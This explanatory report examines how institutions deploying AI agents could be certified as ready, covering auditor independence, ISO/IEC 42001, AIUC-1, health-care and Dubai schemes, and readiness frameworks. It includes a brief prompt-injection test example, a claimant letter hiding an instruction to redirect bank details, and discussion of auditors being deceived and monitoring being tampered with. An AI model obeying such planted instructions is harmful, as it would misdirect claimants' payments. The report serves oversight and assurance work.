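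An assessor's presence can also change how people work during a visit. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* examined admissions at 1,984 hospitals from three weeks before each Joint Commission visit to three weeks after it. Patients admitted in the week of the visit were slightly less likely to die, perhaps because staff were more careful than usual. Reviewers who expect a test may also be more careful, so the second examiner at the benefits agency should compare test results with a sample of decisions from weeks when nobody was visiting.

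### Selection and effect

If reviewers at certified benefits offices miss 10% of planted errors and reviewers at other offices miss 25%, that gap may have existed before any office was certified.

| Errors missed | Before certification | After certification | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices that became certified | 12% | 10% | −2 points |
| Other offices | 26% | 25% | −1 point |

Fourteen points of the 15-point gap existed before certification. The certified offices improved by one point more than the others, so certification appears to account for at most about one point of the gap.

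Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel examined whether certified safety-management systems in the United States attract safer workplaces or make workplaces safer, and found evidence of both. Safer workplaces were more likely to become certified, and their injuries then fell further than at comparable workplaces without a certificate. This result is more favorable to certification than the hospital comparison, partly because it compares certified workplaces with uncertified ones rather than with holders of a rival certificate. But these employers chose to be certified, and an employer that wants fewer injuries may use the system properly where one forced to adopt it might only fill in the forms.

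A vendor deciding whether to give an agency access to a powerful AI agent mainly wants to know whether the agency is good, so a certificate that only sorts good agencies from bad ones is enough. A government deciding whether to make certification compulsory needs to know whether certification makes agencies better. Once every agency has to apply, applying no longer distinguishes the agencies that wanted to be certified, so the certificate can sort good agencies from bad ones only if assessors fail the bad ones.

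The effect of certification is hard to judge without a comparison group. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* (2020) found that deaths within 30 days of admission for heart attack and stroke fell at South Korean hospitals after accreditation. Staffing levels and the mix of patients had not changed significantly. Accreditation may have helped, but treatment for both conditions could have been improving everywhere.

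Evidence on outside assessment of AI is at a much earlier stage. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built an assessment with interview questions for everyone involved, a rubric of good practice and a report template. They tried it on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. The assessment found problems specific to each system. They did not test whether a better process leads to better outcomes, which they say would need long studies across many fields. They define a third-party assessor as someone from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. By that definition the benefits agency's internal auditors might qualify, though under ISO/IEC's vocabulary their audit would be first-party.

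### A certified company that hid its materials

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. A German certification body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved the company's quality system and continued to audit it. PIP knew when the auditors were coming, so its staff had time to hide the industrial silicone and its paperwork. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after reports of ruptured implants increased.

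The auditors may have accurately described what they saw. A factory can have written procedures, trained staff and tidy records, and still use the wrong material whenever the auditors are away. A quality system helps an organisation that wants to make a good product do so consistently, but it protects much less against managers who have decided to cheat.

An unannounced visit would have given staff less time to hide anything, but auditors could still have missed the fraud if they had spent the visit reading procedures in a meeting room. Purchase records would have helped. In a hypothetical example, a company sells implants containing a total of ten tonnes of gel each year but has invoices for only two tonnes of the approved kind. An auditor could find the problem by comparing the two figures, without visiting the storeroom.

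An assessor could use the same cross-check on an agency that claims to review every payment reduction, comparing the approvals with the staff rota and door-entry records. If an officer approved 300 reductions during a week of annual leave, either somebody else was using the officer's account or software was entering the approvals. To mislead the assessor, the agency would have to falsify several unconnected sets of records, some of which belong to other departments.

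### AI Assurance Levels

Readers of a certificate rarely know how thoroughly the assessor checked. Brundage and colleagues want audits of the most advanced AI developers to report their thoroughness as one of four AI Assurance Levels. Auditors at the lowest level rely mostly on what the company tells them, while those at the highest should be able to detect a company that is trying to deceive them.

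| Level | How auditors work | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Test the system from outside for weeks or a few months, and rely on company statements | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Gather direct evidence for months and repeat some of the company's own tests | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
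| 3, high | Monitor for several years, with the right to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Verify continuously, including by inspecting hardware and making unannounced visits | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all such developers, and the second as a near-term goal for those closest to the state of the art. They say the costs are very uncertain. In January 2026, they considered the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible, and thought the two might not be ready until 2027 even with heavy investment.

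Each level comes with a sample conclusion that shows what the label adds. At the first level, an auditor might report finding no evidence of a dangerous capability "within our three-week evaluation". At the second, the auditor could report that it reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Readers can see that neither conclusion rules out a hidden system.

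The levels concern developers and would be far too expensive for a county benefits office, but an assessor of the agency could use the same distinction. A visit spent on interviews and the stop procedure would give limited assurance. A visit in which the assessor ran a stop drill and repeated part of the agency's seeded-error test would give moderate assurance. PIP would probably have fooled the assessor on either visit, because auditors at both levels assume that the company is not deceiving them.

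Brundage and colleagues insist that someone other than the company pay the auditor, but only from the third level up. They want stronger safeguards from the second level, including waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The Gujarat results are a reason to change who pays before the third level. Auditors there misreported simple physical measurements while their clients were paying them, and a cheap, short audit gives a dishonest auditor even more opportunity to misreport.

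### Grading the auditor, the technology and the evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence instead of its depth. One of their three scales rates who controls the auditor, in four steps numbered from 0 to 3. The other two concern the technology the auditor uses and the records it relies on. On the scale for control, Gujarat's auditors were at 2 while the factories hired them, and the experiment in effect moved them to 3.

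| Grade | Technology shared with the agent under audit | Tampering that would show in the records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same model, instructions, tools and hosting | None, because the records are the agent's own account |
| 1 | Different version of the model, with some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Changes made by the agent |
| 2 | Different model, vendor and tools, and at most a shared cloud | Later changes by the operator or provider as well |
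| 3 | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | Records that the provider made up in the first place as well |

The technology scale exists because auditors increasingly use AI themselves. If the benefits agent misreads a disability payment as income, a second agent built on the same model may well misread it too, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Adding more AI checkers helps less than one might hope. If *n* checkers make correlated mistakes, with correlation *ρ* between any two, they are worth about

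*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which nine AI judges, from seven families of models, were worth about two. By this formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.44. A person who works through the case by hand shares none of the agent's components, though a hard case may fool them both.

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, on the grounds that someone who wants an undeserved good result will attack the weakest point.

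### Two readiness claims, graded

Suppose the benefits agency claims that its reviewers catch 82% of the agent's errors. The agency might have tested itself and signed the result, or its funder might have sent an assessor. The scheme grades audits of agents, so it needs one adjustment to grade a claim about an institution. The agency is now the party with a reason to hide failures, so a record that it can edit should count as self-reported.

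| | Self-declared | External |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Colleagues under the same director: 1 | An assessor whom the funder appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access: 3 |
| Technology | A second agent on the same model plants the errors and marks the answers: 0 | The assessor's staff plant errors by hand and take the results directly from the payment system: 3 |
| Evidence | A spreadsheet that the agency can edit: 0 | Signed records, with a digital fingerprint that an outsider holds, so that later changes would show: 2 |
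| Overall | 0 | 2 |

Both versions report 82%, but the first figure could be wrong for three reasons. The agency could fix two of these problems without hiring anyone. Its staff could plant errors by hand, using decisions reversed on appeal, and transfer the results directly from the payment system into signed records with an outside fingerprint. The grades would then be 1, 3 and 2, for an overall grade of 1. To raise the overall grade, the agency would need an outside auditor.

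If an outside assessor lets the agency export the results and email them later, the evidence score drops to 0, and so does the overall grade, no matter how independent the assessor is.

Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations suggest that an outside auditor is not always the best first purchase. In their model, an internal team with different technology and the strongest records finds and reports about 52% of the faults that are hardest for it to catch. An external firm that uses the same model as the audited agent finds and reports about 9%. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the values behind these percentages rather than measuring them in real audits, and they warn against quoting the results as detection rates for any real system. Their calculations also leave out false alarms and any testing that human auditors do themselves, and that testing could be most of the work in a benefits office.

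The overall grade can also be misleading. In the model, the internal team gets an overall grade of 1 but outperforms an audit graded 2 on all three scales, the minimum that Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest for high-risk uses. They therefore want auditors to publish all three grades. A funder that required an overall grade of at least 2 would reject the internal team's better audit.

A high grade doesn't show which cases the test covered. Ghanem and Al-Bander ask auditors to state separately whether each set of observations was complete, which population it came from, and what they left out and why. Suppose the funder's assessor tested all six reviewers on housing claims from Monday to Friday. Even if nobody could alter the records unnoticed and the 82% was accurate, the results would be no evidence about food-benefit claims or the two people who work on Saturdays.

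## Certificates now offered for AI governance and AI agents

An institution can already choose from several certificates for its use of AI. ISO/IEC 42001 certifies an organisation's procedures for managing AI, and AIUC-1 certifies an agent, usually at its vendor's request. Health-care accreditors have begun to assess organisations that use AI, and a public commissioner in Dubai's financial centre approves the bodies that issue certificates. The imagined benefits agency could hold an ISO certificate and buy an agent with an AIUC-1 certificate, yet still not know whether its own staff can stop that agent at 9 p.m. on a Friday.

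### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, was the first international standard to set requirements for an AI management system, according to *LAAF* (2026). ISO/IEC (2025) defines such a system as the parts of an organisation that establish policies, objectives and processes for providing, developing or using AI. An agency that only buys AI can therefore apply. The standard's controls cover policy, roles, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, transparency and relationships with third parties. An applicant determines which controls it needs to address its risks and lists them in a "statement of applicability".

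A certification company then audits the applicant in two stages. LRQA, one such company, describes the process in its *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*. In stage 1, which usually takes two days, auditors read the applicant's policies, risk assessment and plans and decide whether the applicant is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they check whether staff do what the documents say. By then the applicant must have completed at least one internal audit and one management review, so it needs some operating history.

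At the benefits agency, an auditor would confirm in stage 1 that there is a written procedure for reviewing payment reductions. In stage 2, the auditor might interview two reviewers, watch them handle a few claims and read last month's approvals. The rules for certifiers require interviews, observation and a review of records, according to *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for certification bodies from NABCB, the Indian board that accredits them. LRQA also mentions functional testing of a sample of controls, so an auditor could ask a technician to withdraw the agent's credentials. But the rules don't require a stop drill or planted errors, so an auditor could find the procedure in good order without learning how many wrong reductions the reviewers let through.

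Audits rarely surprise the client. The certifier agrees the dates with the client in advance, and a guide from the client normally accompanies each auditor. Certifiers may make short-notice or unannounced visits, but mainly to investigate a complaint, respond to a change or follow up a suspension. If a client works in shifts, the audit plan has to take account of what happens on them. This rule would help the benefits agency's claimants, because an auditor could use it to justify a visit on a Friday night.

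The agency could close much of the gap itself through the objectives it sets for its AI management system. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers, requires auditors to determine whether the organisation has achieved those objectives. If one objective is that reviewers catch at least 90% of planted errors, the auditors have to look for evidence that they do, whereas if it is that every reviewer completes a training course, the auditors will look for attendance records. An agency could receive the same certificate with either objective, but it would be easier to get with the training objective.

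The same problem affects how auditors grade their findings. LRQA delays approval over a "major nonconformity", such as a missing part of the management system or a failure that puts its objectives in serious doubt. An applicant with a minor nonconformity needs only a plan to correct it. Suppose a technician tries to withdraw the agent's credentials and cannot. The auditor has clear evidence that the agency broke its own rule if the agency's procedure requires a halt within an hour at any time of day, but much weaker evidence if it requires a halt "where appropriate".

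### Scope and duration of the ISO certificate

An ISO certificate applies only to the activities in its scope, which the organisation proposes. Suppose the agency has a tool that answers caseworkers' questions and an agent that changes payments. It could apply for a certificate that covers only the tool. ISO/IEC 42006 limits this choice somewhat by requiring the certifier to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the risk assessment covers connections to services outside the scope. If the tool and the agent shared a claims database, the auditors would ask about that connection, but they would not audit how the agency supervises the agent.

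The certificate must state its scope and the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, and the holder may not imply that it covers anything else. A funder can ask the certifier what the scope is and whether the certificate is still valid, but would have to get the audit report from the agency, because the certifier must normally keep the report confidential.

Even within its scope, the certificate covers only the organisation's procedures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as proof of a documented, audited process for identifying and treating AI risks, not proof that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. The standard also does not cover whether staff understand the systems they work with, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). This omission could matter a great deal at the benefits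 agency, where a reviewer who does not know how the agent reads income documents can follow the review procedure exactly and still approve the wrong payment.

*CEDAR-42001* (2026) suggests a way to build on the standard without rewriting it. The method was designed for AI that controls physical equipment, and its test case was an accident involving a Cruise robotaxi. It keeps the verdict on each ISO audit finding and adds a separate diagnosis of the system's security. A readiness scheme could similarly accept the ISO certificate as evidence of policies and roles, then add a seeded-error test and a stop drill.

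The certificate lasts three years. Certifiers must return at least once in each calendar year between full audits, and LRQA normally returns every six months. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* says that an annual visit takes a third as long as the initial audit, lasts from two days to five or more, and consists of document review and meetings. If the benefits agent's vendor replaced the model every three months, the agency would use 12 versions over the certificate's three years, and most of them would be introduced and replaced between annual visits. The agency must tell its certifier about major changes to its management system and processes, but it could reasonably conclude that a vendor's model update isn't a major change.

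### Rules for ISO certifiers

National accreditation bodies such as NABCB check the certifiers. Since July 2025 they have been able to use ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifiers (ISO, 2025). Many of the new requirements concern conflicts of interest. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". It can point out opportunities for improvement but not recommend specific solutions. The people who did the audit may not decide whether to grant the certificate.

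The standard also sets minimum experience for auditors:

- education equivalent to university level;
- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems;
- 24 hours of training that covers AI management system audits;
- ten days of auditing, or three audits, within the past five years.

A team leader must also have taken part in at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Until the end of 2027, three information-security audits count instead, so someone could lead an AI audit without having taken part in one before. The exception helps a new field get started, and many of the skills carry over. But an information-security auditor is better prepared to check who can open a file than to judge whether a benefits officer is reviewing claims or just clicking through them. The required knowledge covers AI, the law and the client's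 sector, but not how to test human reviewers.

Certifiers must also have insurance or an equivalent for injury, damage and financial loss, with cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. This gives them a reason to be careful, although it covers only failures to meet their certification obligations, not faults in a client's AI.

These rules are stricter than the ones for most auditors of AI, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier, just as factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors before the experiment there changed who paid. Ghanem and Al-Bander place the standard's impartiality rules on only one of their three scales, the one for who controls the auditor. A certifier could follow these rules and still rely on logs its client can edit.

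### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 involves much more testing of what an agent does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025. The company that sells the agent is usually the one that applies. The controls cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for consulting services, counts 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls.

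An outside auditor collects evidence and writes the report. Sensiba, a firm with provisional approval to do these audits, says the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs. AIUC itself tests the agent with thousands of adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to make it misbehave. To test the benefits agent, for example, a tester might submit a claimant's letter with a hidden instruction to change the bank details on another claim. A company that already has AI governance in place may be able to get certified in five to ten weeks, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*.

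Certification of voice agents sold by the company ElevenLabs involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks. If an agent resisted all of 5,000 attacks drawn at random from some population of attacks, a tester could be 95% confident that fewer than

1 − 0.05^(1/5000) ≈ 0.06%

of the attacks in that population would succeed. This is strong evidence about attacks of the kinds tested. It is weaker evidence about an attacker who has studied the tests and tries something else.

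The audit is annual, but AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every quarter. This suits agents whose models change often and is far more frequent than anything ISO certification requires. However, the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, a review by a cybersecurity executive, advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly test results too. It also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society controls.

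AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its products count as agents and which tools and data flows the audit covers. A vendor might certify an agent that reads claims and drafts letters. If a benefits agency then connected it to the payment system, the agency would be running a combination that nobody had tested. An October 2026 opinion piece in Observer that is favourable to AIUC-1 acknowledges that buyers must still check the permissions, data access and system connections they give an agent.

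The certificate is based on tests of the agent's own errors, so it does not show that a buyer can supervise the agent. The vendor cannot know how many changes the buyer's staff will review or how many errors they will catch.

### The dispute over AIUC's several roles

AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist argues that AI needs independent testers like his company, just as cars do. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing," he told Fortune (2025). Critics reply that AIUC is not very independent. It writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step.

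AIUC also accredits the auditors, a job that national accreditation bodies do for ISO certifiers. The vendor chooses its auditor, and the audit firms compete for repeat business. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when debt issuers paid the agencies that rated their debt, and the ratings were inflated.

The founders answer that insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict, because it would lose money if a certified agent caused insured losses. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, an interview with co-founder Rajiv Dattani, says that the tester has "skin in the game" and that the cover comes through the insurance market Lloyd's of London. The reply has some force, because an insurer that pays for its own mistakes has a better incentive than rating agencies, which did not have to compensate investors each time a highly rated bond defaulted.

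How much better depends on who pays the claims. Suppose that AIUC gains *G* in fees and premiums by certifying a weak agent, that the weakness adds *p* to the chance of a claim, that the claim would cost *L*, and that AIUC itself bears a share *s* of the cost. Being lenient loses money only if

*s* × *p* × *L* > *G*.

With made-up figures of *G* = $100,000, *p* = 5% and *L* = $5 million, the expected extra cost is $250,000. AIUC would lose money by being lenient if it bore all of that cost, but it would profit if other insurers at Lloyd's covered 80%, leaving AIUC with $50,000. Those insurers would have a reason to check AIUC's tests, and they could withdraw their cover if claims mounted.

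Insurance also works best against losses that somebody notices and claims for. If an agent sends a large sum to the wrong account, the vendor or its customer will probably make a claim. If it underpays 4,000 people by €20 a month, most may never find out, and AIUC would pay nothing. An insurer can also accept a risky agent and charge a higher premium, which protects the insurer but not the people the agent deals with.

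AIUC could answer part of the objection by letting an outside body repeat a random sample of its tests, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat, and publish the differences. This would give buyers a way to check AIUC's results without requiring it to give up its insurance business.

### Health-care accreditation for users of AI

Health care comes closest to certifying the institutions that use AI, because accreditors there already examine how hospitals and other providers work. (Accreditation again means approval of the provider.) In 2025 URAC, a nonprofit that accredits US health-care organisations, opened an accreditation for health-care AI with separate tracks for developers and users. A hospital on the users' track must explain how it governs its AI tools, trains its staff and monitors the tools in use. URAC both writes the standards and decides whom to accredit.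 Its accreditations normally last three years, and its reviewers work mainly from documents and interviews.

This is closer to a readiness certificate than AIUC-1 is, because the applicant is the organisation whose staff will watch the AI. A hospital could show that a named doctor is responsible for a tool that drafts referral letters, and that someone checks a sample of letters every month. The hospital would still need a separate test to show that doctors notice when a letter names the wrong drug.

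The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. It issued the guidance jointly with the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies. The guidance covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, continuing checks on quality, reporting of safety incidents, risk and bias, and staff training. The two organizations planned to follow it with playbooks and a voluntary certification. The guidance is not a certificate, and a hospital can adopt it without anyone examining whether it has the people to carry it out.

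The Joint Commission's "tracer" method would suit the certification. Its surveyors pick a patient and follow that person's care through the hospital, asking each member of staff what they did and why. A surveyor could do the same with a piece of AI output, such as a referral letter, and find out who read it, how long that took, what the reader would have done about a mistake, and whether the hospital heard about the last mistake. A tracer covers too few cases to measure what share of mistakes staff catch, but it could quickly show if nobody reads the letters.

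Some health systems are also organising as buyers. Mount Sinai Health System and Denver Health have joined PACT AI, a group formed in summer 2026 to promote independent verification of AI systems. Observer says the group's value will depend on whether its members adopt common requirements and keep to them.

### A public commissioner in Dubai

The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) is a free zone with its own data-protection law and a Commissioner of Data Protection who enforces it. Since September 2023, Regulation 10 under that law has covered personal data processed by autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, including AI. It places duties on both the organisation that deploys such a system and whoever operates it on that organisation's behalf. For high-risk processing, the system must meet the Commissioner's certification requirements and the organisation must appoint an Autonomous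 Systems Officer. Under a framework from 2026, the Commissioner accredits the bodies that issue the certificates.

A certifier in the DIFC therefore answers to a public authority that sells no insurance and can act against organisations that deploy AI. No comparable authority oversees certifiers for AIUC-1. Public accreditation does not guarantee independence, because a certifier approved by the Commissioner may still depend on fees from the firms it certifies.

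The certificate is also tied to a data-protection law, which limits what it can show about oversight. Suppose a bank in the DIFC uses an agent to decide which customers get a loan extension. The agent could have lawful access to accurate data and still apply the bank's rules wrongly. The duty to appoint an officer puts a named person in charge, much like the duty to assign competent overseers under the EU AI Act. The bank would have to demonstrate separately that this person would notice the mistakes and could halt the agent during a public holiday.

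### Coverage of the five capacities and reviewer performance

The table compares the two certificates open to organisations in any sector on the five capacities an assessor could test before launch and on the performance of reviewers. "On paper" includes interviews and records.

| | ISO/IEC 42001, held by the institution | AIUC-1, held by the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Register of agents | On paper, within the chosen scope | Left out |
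| Permissions | On paper, and auditors may test a sample live | Tested live, but on the set-up the vendor chose |
| Records | On paper, and auditors may test a sample live | On paper, including the vendor's logs |
| Stopping an agent | On paper, and auditors may test a sample live | Left out for the buyer's staff |
| Handling incidents | On paper | On paper, for the vendor |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Left out, unless the institution makes it an objective | Left out |

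The health-care and DIFC schemes would improve on AIUC-1 mainly by putting duties on the organisation that uses the AI. But neither the Joint Commission's guidance nor the appointment of an officer under Regulation 10 is a live test of that organisation's reviewers.

The existing certificates could still save an assessor some work at the benefits agency. If a recent ISO audit report covered the payment agent, the assessor could spend less time on policies and job descriptions. If the vendor's latest quarterly test results were available, the assessor could check that the agency was using the tested version with the same tools instead of repeating thousands of attacks on the agent. The assessor could then spend most of the visit on the reviewers and the stop drill.

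## Scope, expiry and who can require a certificate

The issuer of a readiness certificate has to decide how much of the institution it covers and when it expires. Someone with power over the institution usually has to require the certificate, because an agency with a deadline for finding a vendor is unlikely to volunteer for an examination it might fail.

### The whole institution, a class of uses or one deployment

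The imagined benefits agency runs six agents. Three can change payments, and the others answer questions or send reminders. An assessor could certify the whole agency, its use of agents that can change payments, or only the agent that handles food benefits.

| Scope | What the assessor tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | The register, the incident plan and the authority to order a halt | Good general procedures can hide weak reviewers in one office |
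| Class of uses | The stop procedure, and reviewers for a sample of similar agents | Agents outside the sample may differ from those in it |
| One deployment | One agent, its permissions and the people who review its work | Every new agent needs another assessment |

ISO/IEC 42001 is closest to the first. Its certifiers now also sell narrower assessments. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three that the British Standards Institution launched in October 2026. One tests how a finished application performs with the customer's own data and guardrails. It measures, for example, whether the application's answers are correct, but does not assess the staff who check them.

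A class of uses could include work in several departments. The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026) assesses government activities regardless of which department carries them out, to find where agents would be most valuable and which risks to manage first. Checking a claimant's income is much the same for housing and food benefits, so reviewers in both offices could take similar tests. Each office would still have to take the tests separately, because one may be short of staff.

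The agency could save money by combining scopes. Suppose a full assessment of one deployment takes 20 assessor-days, eight of them on parts that all six agents share, such as the incident plan. Six separate assessments would take 120 days. Assessing the shared parts once would reduce that to 8 + (6 × 12) = 80 days. Sorting the agents into two classes and testing one from each would take only 32 days, but the agency would then be running four agents based on tests of the other two.

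### Institutional Alignment Readiness

Legara and colleagues, who work at an AI centre in the Philippine Department of Education, argue for assessing one system at a time. A ministry may be ready for AI in general, they point out, and still lack the trained operators or data agreements that a particular system needs. Their framework, Institutional Alignment Readiness, has five dimensions:

- **Institutional and operational compatibility:** someone can approve or refuse the system, and it fits the work of front-line staff.
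- **Data ecosystem maturity:** the institution can obtain and share data that represent the people the system will serve.
- **Human oversight capacity:** qualified reviewers can override the system and refer people for help.
- **Fiscal sustainability:** there is money to maintain the system after the pilot.
- **Regulatory alignment readiness:** the institution has settled questions of privacy, consent and redress.

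The framework comes from two projects in a large public education system. One estimates young pupils' body measurements from photographs to identify children who may need a referral. The team had an early model within two months of a first school visit. Collecting data from more schools then took over six additional months, because the team had to negotiate approval and access at many sites. About a dozen schools have used the system.

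The other project looks for early signs of learning difficulties in recordings of children speaking and reading aloud. It replaced one that failed because the necessary data did not exist. Before a broader launch, internal reviewers made several demands, few of which concerned the model itself. They insisted on limits on who could see a child's risk score, a formal route for referrals, safeguards against stigmatising labels, and a plan for changes of leadership.

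An institution can be at one of four stages: not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot, or ready for broader deployment. A team that includes technical staff, front-line operators and an outside reviewer would judge readiness before the pilot and again at each later stage. Legara and colleagues decline to set a score, because two cases cannot justify universal cut-offs or weights. Bousetouane's readiness index does use a score, which it converts into bands such as "ready with caveats". A score makes agencies easier to compare, but someone has to know where to set the cut-offs.

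The two cases do not validate the framework, because Legara and colleagues derived its five dimensions from those same projects, and neither project had reached broader deployment. Nobody has yet shown that institutions judged ready do better than others. The researchers want independent teams to try the framework in other countries and sectors before anyone recommends it for general use. Two cases are also too little evidence for their claim that each dimension is independently necessary. For now, the framework is useful as a list of questions and a way to sort the answers.

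### Blocking gaps, limits and monitoring

The framework sorts an institution's gaps by how they should affect deployment. A blocking gap means the deployment must not go ahead, a scoping gap limits it, and a monitoring gap lets it proceed while somebody tracks the problem. Legara and colleagues suggest that doubts about whether data sharing is legal might block a system, while a shortage of trained operators might only confine it to a pilot.

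A gap's category depends on the deployment plan. The lack of a weekend technician is a blocking gap if the benefits agent will run day and night, but the agency can solve the problem by running it only on weekdays. For each gap, an assessor can therefore ask whether a smaller deployment would make it harmless.

Suppose an assessor visits the benefits agency and finds five gaps:

| Finding | Kind of gap | Consequence |
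|---|---|---|
| The technician cannot withdraw the agent's credentials | Blocking | No approval until a repeat drill succeeds |
| Nobody can stop the agent at night or at weekends | Scoping | It runs on weekdays from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., and the payment system holds its queue at other times |
| Reviewers caught 41 of 50 planted errors | Scoping | Two officers approve each reduction, up to 100 a day |
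| Few trial claims were in languages other than English | Monitoring | An officer checks 50 such claims a week |
| Money for two of the six reviewers runs out in nine months | Scoping | The approval ends after nine months |

The limit of 100 comes from the errors the agency is prepared to tolerate. The reviewers' result supports a catch rate of only about 70%. If 5% of the agent's proposed reductions are wrong, one reviewer would let through

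100 × 5% × 30% = 1.5

wrong reductions a day. A second reviewer who also caught 70%, independently of the first, would cut that to 0.45, or about one every two days. The real figure would be higher, since both would tend to miss the same difficult cases. Two reviews of four minutes each would take about 13 of the team's 30 productive hours a day, leaving 17 for other checks.

Once the technician passes the repeat drill, the agency receives conditional approval. The agent may read claims, request documents and propose changes, but officers must approve every reduction. The payment system enforces the daily limit and the permitted hours, so nobody has to remember them.

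### What should reopen the approval

The certificate needs an expiry date to catch slow changes that nobody would think to report, such as reviewers becoming less careful, but sudden changes need to be dealt with before that date.

| Change | What it could undermine | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | The number and kind of mistakes | The comparison on old claims and, if the results differ, the seeded-error test |
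| New permissions | The limits on the harm the agent can do | The permissions test and the stop drill |
| More volume | The time available for each review | The staffing calculation, and the seeded-error test if reviewers must work faster |
| Loss of key staff | The catch rate or the ability to halt the agent | The tests that depended on the people who left |

The agency should set thresholds for staff departures in advance. If two of its six reviewers left, the team's capacity would fall from 450 cases a day to 300, and it would lose a third of the people whose catch rate the assessor measured. Losing the only technician who can withdraw credentials would matter, even though losing one reviewer might not.

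The agency also has a reason to overlook changes that would require another test. Its contract could require the vendor to tell both the agency and the assessor about model changes, and the assessor could compare the staff list with the payroll every few months. Changes to security products also need checking. According to Biometric Update, NCC Group's assessment of the FIOR gateway covers version 26.2, so an agency that installs a later version cannot assume the findings still apply.

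An expired approval should have a practical effect. If the agent's credentials for the payment system expire on the same day as the approval, and only the body that grants the approval can order their renewal, the agent automatically loses its power to change payments.

### Who could require a certificate

At least five parties could demand a certificate from an institution that buys an agent. Each has some power over the buyer and some reason to misuse that power.

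| Party | Lever | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Sector regulator | A licence condition or an order to stop | It may want to protect its earlier decisions or promote its sector |
| Central government department | Spending approval or binding instructions | It may have promised savings from AI |
| Funder | Conditions on approval or money | It saves money when an agent underpays claimants |
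| Insurer | Refusal of cover or a higher premium | It earns premiums, and pays nothing for harm that nobody claims for |
| Seller | Refusal or withdrawal of access | It earns revenue from the customers it accepts |

A regulator with the legal power to refuse approval, like those in aviation and banking, is in the strongest position to require a certificate. Many public agencies have no such regulator for their ordinary work. A central department can act faster by refusing to sign off on the purchase, but it may be the same department that set the deadline.

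A funder can reach agencies that a central department does not control, as the federal guidance on food benefits in 2024 showed. It would do better to withhold approval for the agent than money that claimants need. A funder that pays for the benefits should also have to count underpayments as carefully as overpayments, or it may be too lenient with an agent whose only errors are underpayments.

Observer reports that cyber insurers made multi-factor authentication, a login that requires more than a password, a condition of cover, and companies that wanted to stay insured adopted it. Insurers could check fairly easily whether a company used it. To base premiums on oversight capacity, they would need to know how often weak oversight leads to losses, and there is little data. Banks have pooled anonymised records of operational losses since 2002, and their database now holds more than a million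 events. Institutions that use agents would need a similar database. Insurers would still have no influence over an agency that covers its own losses instead of buying insurance.

### OpenAI's screening of its customers

A seller can refuse a customer without any new law. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work, then extend it to more defenders.

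Access now runs through a programme called Daybreak, which has two tiers, Blue and Red. According to OpenAI, most security teams should begin with Blue, while Red is for advanced work such as authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. Only organisations approved for Red can switch on a setting that makes Astra refuse fewer cybersecurity requests, including for their Blue users. Without that setting, Astra keeps its standard safeguards. Individuals cannot apply for Red, and buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

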